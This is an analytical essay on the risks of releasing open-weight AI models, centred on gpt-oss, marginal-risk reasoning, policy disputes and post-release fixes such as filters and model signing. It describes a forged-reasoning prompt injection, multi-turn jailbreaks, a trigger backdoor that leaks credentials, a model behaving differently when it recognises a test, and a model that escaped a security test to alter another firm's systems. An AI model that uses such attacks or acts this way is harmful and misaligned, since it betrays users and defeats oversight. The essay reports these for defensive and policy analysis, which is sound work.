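On July 12, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed gpt-oss indefinitely. Phillips reported in the South China Morning Post that Altman wanted time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" (*OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*). Altman had already postponed the release once, in June.

OpenAI delayed an open-weight model that it had planned to launch the following week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, explained the high standard for release by writing, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't retire the model later. The company released it on August 5 (Fortune, 2025), about three weeks late.

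Neither the model card nor the malicious fine-tuning paper identifies which tests OpenAI ran while it delayed gpt-oss, so outsiders can't tell how much the delay improved the model or the evidence about it. But rivals released models during the delay, which affected one of OpenAI's main arguments for releasing gpt-oss.

### The marginal-risk argument

Absolute risk is the harm a model could enable, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the harm its release adds to what existing models and tools already enable. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. This is partly reasonable, because nobody can recall the existing open models either, and attackers will still have them. But a mistaken comparison also does more harm when the developer cannot recall the model.

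The argument for release has three premises:

1. Open models of similar ability already exist.
2. Attackers can obtain and use them.
3. The new model adds little to what attackers can do with them.

If all three are true, the release should cause little extra harm.

**Whether similar models exist.** Models similar to gpt-oss existed, but two of the three that OpenAI used for comparison, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during its testing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, dates Kimi K2 to July 11 and the July version of Qwen 3 Thinking to July 25. If OpenAI tested the July version, one of its comparison models came out between the planned and actual launches of gpt-oss.

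In the model card, OpenAI cites these two rivals' progress as the reason gpt-oss added little in biology. The model would have seemed to add more if OpenAI had compared it only with DeepSeek R1. Marginal risk therefore depends on the release date, and a developer can lower it by waiting for a competitor's release, without making its own model any safer. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed for this reason.

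On TroubleshootingBench, a test of errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rivals, both before and after malicious fine-tuning. The rivals' lack of special training and tools may explain part of the difference. But this test resembles real laboratory work more closely than most of the others, so an overall judgement that the models are similar could hide an important advantage.

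Since no open model was consistently best at biology, different models may be good at different steps. An attacker could plan with one and solve laboratory problems with another. To find out what a release adds, a developer should compare what an attacker can do with all existing tools to what they could do if they also had the new model.

**Whether attackers can use the existing models.** Closed models are a weaker basis for comparison than open ones, because attackers have to get past the developer's controls. A new open model could also add to the danger without scoring higher than an existing one, if it costs less to run and so lets attackers make many more attempts for the same money. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. The closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost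 $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, which cost $0.28.

It is hard to establish that a new model adds little risk when some test scores are uncertain by several percentage points, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Even a small increase in risk can matter if many developers each add one.

### Small increases that add up

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any single model being a clear leap. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

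Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of a dangerous skill, and experts consider 60% too dangerous to release. Ten developers then publish models in turn, each scoring 3 points above the last. After *n* releases, the best score is:

40 + 3*n*

The seventh model scores 61% and crosses the limit. The tenth scores 70%, which is 30 points above the starting level. Each developer can truthfully report an increase of only 3 points, which could look like random variation on a test with about 100 questions.

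General ability has risen in a similar way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. The open models DeepSeek R1 (May version), Qwen 3 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 were released between May 2025 and April 2026. Each scored less than 4 points above the one before, but the last scored 9.4 points above the first. That is more than the gap of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index doesn't measure danger directly, but these scores show that small gains can add up to a large change in less than a year.

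Developers could compare each new model with those available on a fixed date, so that earlier increases still count. They could also set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did when it required gpt-oss to stay below High capability, although METR objected that OpenAI had not made all its criteria public.

Neither remedy fully solves the problem for a developer acting alone. If the seventh developer in the example withholds its model, which scores 61%, attackers still have one that scores 58%, and an eighth developer may publish something better next month. Withholding the model therefore prevents little harm. A shared limit would work better, but only if it applied to competitors in other countries too.

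### Whether OpenAI's reasoning still works in late 2026

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that it stayed below High capability and added little to what other open models could do. Since August 2025, it has become harder to argue that a leading open model is below High capability. A developer releasing a weaker model can now more easily argue that it adds little to what other open models can do.

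In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. When it instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

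The gap between open and closed models may be wider than the index shows. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers optimise more for the public tests. The index also leaves out closed models that companies have not released.

AISI's estimate covers only hacking. AISI found a delay of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. It did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

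GLM-5.2 did less well on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going. If it lacked the ability to keep going, better general-purpose training might improve its hacking, as with gpt-oss.

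These delays matter because closed models have moved up OpenAI's risk scale. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking as a precaution, according to the model's system card. Four months later, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 would count as High, because OpenAI uses different tests and also considers other evidence. But a developer releasing a similar model could no longer assume that it was below High, as OpenAI concluded gpt-oss was.

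In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, the highest cyber level in its framework, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. If open models trail by four to seven months, comparable ones would appear between January and April 2027, though this projection could be wrong. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match even the earlier jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

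In July 2025, OpenAI treated the closed ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. If open models trailed by four to six months in biology too, some would have reached that level by about January 2026. Neither Epoch AI nor AISI measured the delay in biology, so this estimate is a reason to test new models carefully rather than evidence that they have crossed the threshold. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability, and that developers would then need new methods to keep releasing models safely.

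The marginal-risk argument still holds for a model clearly weaker than others already available, and it becomes easier to make as those models become more dangerous. It is much weaker for a developer about to release the most capable open model, and no developer can use it to show that a dangerous level of ability is acceptable.

### The 2026 dispute over open models

The decision to release has also become a political issue. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's performance surprised the American industry in July 2026, and that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American research. PPC Land reports that 77 organisations signed a letter on July 24 defending open weights.

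The signatories accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed banning them, CBS News reported. They argued that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect attacks and practise responding to them.

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a post published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever sought one, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that he supported chip export controls, a crackdown on unauthorised copying of models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open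 or closed.

Both sides therefore oppose a general ban on open models. But mandatory tests would matter most when a model failed them. A government would then have to decide whether to stop that model's release, and the argument against a general ban doesn't settle that question.

MacCarthy argues that the US government should review open models before release and ban those that fail. He points to Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of a later version, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that plan to exempt the model from review.

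Reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the objection that review would be pointless because attackers can remove the safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy's reply to that objection, that closed models can lose their safeguards too, is weaker.

Another objection is that a US ban would stop law-abiding companies while attackers abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy responds that a ban could cover Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies, and that agreements with other countries, especially China, could extend it. His argument is strongest for very large models, which most people can't run without rented computers, and much weaker for models that fit on a home machine. A ban would also come too late if it followed publication, so the government would need to see the weights before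 release.

Özcan and colleagues also criticize OpenAI's comparison with existing models, calling it a "moving target" that the company judged by its own rules, without outside oversight. They want shared standards that set stricter release conditions for more capable models.

American AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The institute worries about dependence on Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. A schedule would help businesses plan but would put pressure on the evaluators, so they would need clear authority to delay a model.

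### What the EU code requires

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, allows open releases. Its requirements depend on how much risk a model poses. The Act exempts most models under a free and open-source licence from its technical documentation duties, but their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

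The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models who sign the code's safety chapter must assess severe risks and release a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. Their safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how they plan to distribute the model. A signatory planning an open release would therefore find it hard to rely on refusals that a little fine-tuning removes. One possible safeguard listed in the code is to hold back the weights at first.

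Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train gpt-oss-120b, roughly half the threshold. Its estimates for R1, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 are lower. Computing power alone would therefore not have brought any of these four models under the code's safety chapter, although the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

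## What can still be done after release

A developer keeps learning about a model's failures after publishing it, often from outsiders. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested attacks on gpt-oss the year after its release. Single-message attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded about 7% of the time, while attacks spread over several messages succeeded about 61% of the time. A developer that learns of such a weakness can publish a filter, a warning or a corrected version, or take down its own copy of the model, but these steps help only people who act on them.

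### OpenAI's public search for flaws

On August 5, 2025, the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a public contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-20b, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The contest ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 teams, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

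The contest began on release day, so its findings could not change the published weights. OpenAI could have held it earlier by letting people send prompts to a hosted copy, but they couldn't have examined the model's internals, and one of the most interesting entries relied on doing so.

ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* reports that in that entry, Charles Ye and Jasmine C. added text imitating the model's own reasoning about an invented policy to a user's message. The model then gave information it should have withheld. To find out why, they trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to tell whether a passage came from the system, the user or the model. It classified the forged passage as the model's own reasoning. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, but that ranking can't help if the model mistakes the source. The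 attack also worked on o4-mini, so the weakness wasn't limited to one open model.

Other entrants reported different kinds of failure. A team that included Shuo Chen studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on a model's reasoning. The entrant ndurner, who received an honourable mention, found that the model could leak documents supplied to it and perform differently when it appeared to recognise a test. Holistic AI, one of ten winners, looked at agents built on the model. Most of these descriptions come from the entrants themselves, so they are better evidence of what kinds of flaw exist than of how often each occurs.

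Outsiders can't easily tell whether the contest improved a later model. About two months after it closed, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models built from gpt-oss. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025), their technical report, doesn't mention the contest. The smaller model resisted known jailbreaks slightly less well than gpt-oss-20b, passing 91.6% of the non-violent crime prompts compared with 96.0% for gpt-oss-20b. But OpenAI built these models to classify text, not to chat, so that result is little evidence about its other models. OpenAI could also have trained a later model on the contest entries without announcing it.

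### Filters published beside the weights

Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that a business can run alongside its main one. Given a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, it labels the conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category of any violation. It can check the user's prompt before the main model receives it, and then check the reply, because a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a harmful reply. Meta trained Llama Guard on labelled examples, so it is likely to be most reliable on categories like those in its training data.

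gpt-oss-safeguard lets the business write the rules itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict along with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy against posts about cheating, for example. If the forum later finds a gap in the policy, it can rewrite the text without training anything.

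This works well for problems found after release. For example, a shop that reads about a new kind of fraud can add it to the policy the same day. The model can also judge a whole conversation, which might help against attacks like Cisco's that build up over several messages.

OpenAI tested the models on two public sets of labelled content and on an internal test. In the internal test, the models had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right.

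| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (closed) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The first column looks worse than it is. If there were five policies and the model judged each one correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵).

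F1 combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged items that really break the rules, and recall, *R*, is the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If precision and recall were both 83%, the filter would miss about one harmful item in six, and about one in six of its flags would be false alarms. Such a filter is useful as one protection among several, but a business shouldn't close a customer's account based on its flags alone. The small model did about as well as the large one on the public sets, so a business with modest hardware loses little by choosing it.

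OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model is also slow and takes a lot of computing to run on all content. For its own products, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the computing in some of its launches.

A filter can also be manipulated, because it has to read the hostile text. In a test where a user's message tried to override the system message, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b followed the system message 73% of the time and the smaller model 51%. Both did worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could change the filter's verdict. A business should test for that before relying on a filter.

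### Corrected versions and why people keep the old ones

A developer can retrain the model and publish new weights, but many honest users will have good reasons not to switch. *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion article in Entrepreneur, points out that a company may have tested its model on hundreds of internal cases. A new version can change the format or tone of the answers, so the company has to repeat those tests. The article presents the freedom to stay on a fixed version as a major advantage of open weights, but that freedom also slows the spread of safety fixes.

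Users who have customised the model have even more work. A law firm that fine-tuned the old version on its contracts has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the corrected one.

The developer can make the decision easier by explaining what failed, how often it failed before and after retraining, and whether the model's ordinary abilities changed. However, fraudsters can also use a detailed notice to learn what still works on the old version. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, announced in Scovetta (2026), *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, deals with this problem. The paper advises businesses to act promptly on new warnings because attackers may be reading them too, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. It also warns that retrained weights may arrive well after a threat appears, and recommends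 keeping filters, access limits and human checks that a business can update quickly.

A corrected version is itself an open release that the developer can't withdraw, so it needs testing before publication. Even narrow retraining can have side effects. After OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to classify content, the new model passed 65.7% of the tests on violent illicit requests in the production-style set, down from 74.4%. OpenAI didn't repeat its worst-case fine-tuning study on the safeguard models, reasoning that it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. Skipping the study was sensible for a small change, but a developer that adds new technical material to fix a finding couldn't justify skipping it on the same grounds.

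### Runway takes down Stable Diffusion 1.5

In his report on LAION-5B, Thiel urged platforms to stop distributing models built on the dataset without safety measures, but Runway's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still available, and it disappeared days later, on August 29, 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of research models it no longer actively maintained.

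Copies remained easy to find. A community page on Hugging Face had the model by September 7, nine days after Runway's page disappeared. In November 2025, Hugging Face showed a figure of 2.36 million beside that copy, which normally means downloads in the past month. Software often downloads models automatically, so the figure isn't a count of people, but it shows that a withdrawn model could remain in heavy use more than a year later.

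In July 2025, forum user aki0327 wanted to train Stable Diffusion v1.5 further, but Runway's page for the model returned an error. The user asked for help in a post titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, and someone replied with the address of a community copy.

Other people kept the model for ordinary reasons. Comfy-Org posted an archive on Hugging Face for testing older models. Its page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes one file as identical to the one Runway had published. By July 2026, another Hugging Face account had a copy of that archive.

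Runway's withdrawal may have stopped some people who followed an old link, but it could hardly stop anyone determined enough to ask on a forum. A hosting site could do more by removing every file with the same hash. That would still miss altered versions, such as Comfy-Org's second file, which has a different hash because it stores the same model at lower precision.

### Confirming that a file is the published one

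Anyone who downloads a copy from a stranger has to trust that the stranger hasn't changed it. A digital signature removes much of the need for that trust. The developer calculates a hash of each file in the release and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. A user checks the signature with the developer's public key, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. If someone has changed even one weight, the check fails.

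If Runway had signed Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this way, a researcher could verify Comfy-Org's copy without Runway's page. Comfy-Org's converted file would fail the check even if Comfy-Org had converted it honestly, so people who compress or fine-tune models have to sign their own versions.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry standard for signing models. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its catalogue. In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA tell businesses to check where a file came from before testing how it behaves, and to record a missing signature as an unresolved risk.

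They put this check first because ordinary testing can miss deliberate tampering. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. When the altered model worked as a coding agent and met the trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. A business could run thousands of normal prompts without setting off the backdoor, but a signature check would reveal at once that the file wasn't Alibaba's.

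A valid signature doesn't mean the model is safe. The developer may have signed a model with a backdoor already in it, or one that helps with fraud. A faulty old version will also still pass the signature check after the developer publishes a better one, unless the developer revokes the old signature and users check for revocations.

Signatures also don't show which of the more than two million models on Hugging Face are altered versions of a faulty original. *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a free tool Cisco has published for tracing this. The tool first compares the models' designs and, if that is inconclusive, compares patterns in the weights that tend to survive fine-tuning. A business could use it to check whether its model descends from one with a known flaw. But the first stage treats models with identical designs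 as related, and developers can train separate models to the same design, so a match at that stage justifies investigating further but doesn't prove descent.

### Using late findings in the next model

A fraudster can ignore all these measures and keep using an unfiltered copy of the old version. When a failure harms people other than the user, the developer therefore gains more by fixing its next model, whose training data and weights it can still change.

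Depending on the failure, the developer can turn a successful jailbreak into new training examples, filter more material out of its next pretraining set, or add the hashes of newly found illegal images to the list it checks before training.

Some companies are trying to make this routine. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and others that links safety tests to further training on the weaknesses those tests find. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that a related public ranking scores models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so a developer can't improve its position just by making a model refuse more.

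There is some evidence that newer models resist attacks better. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones. The GPT-5 models are closed, and many things changed between versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on past failures.

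Contest entries and security reports are often public, so they may end up in the next model's pretraining data. To test whether an old finding is fixed, the developer therefore needs attacks written after it collected that data.
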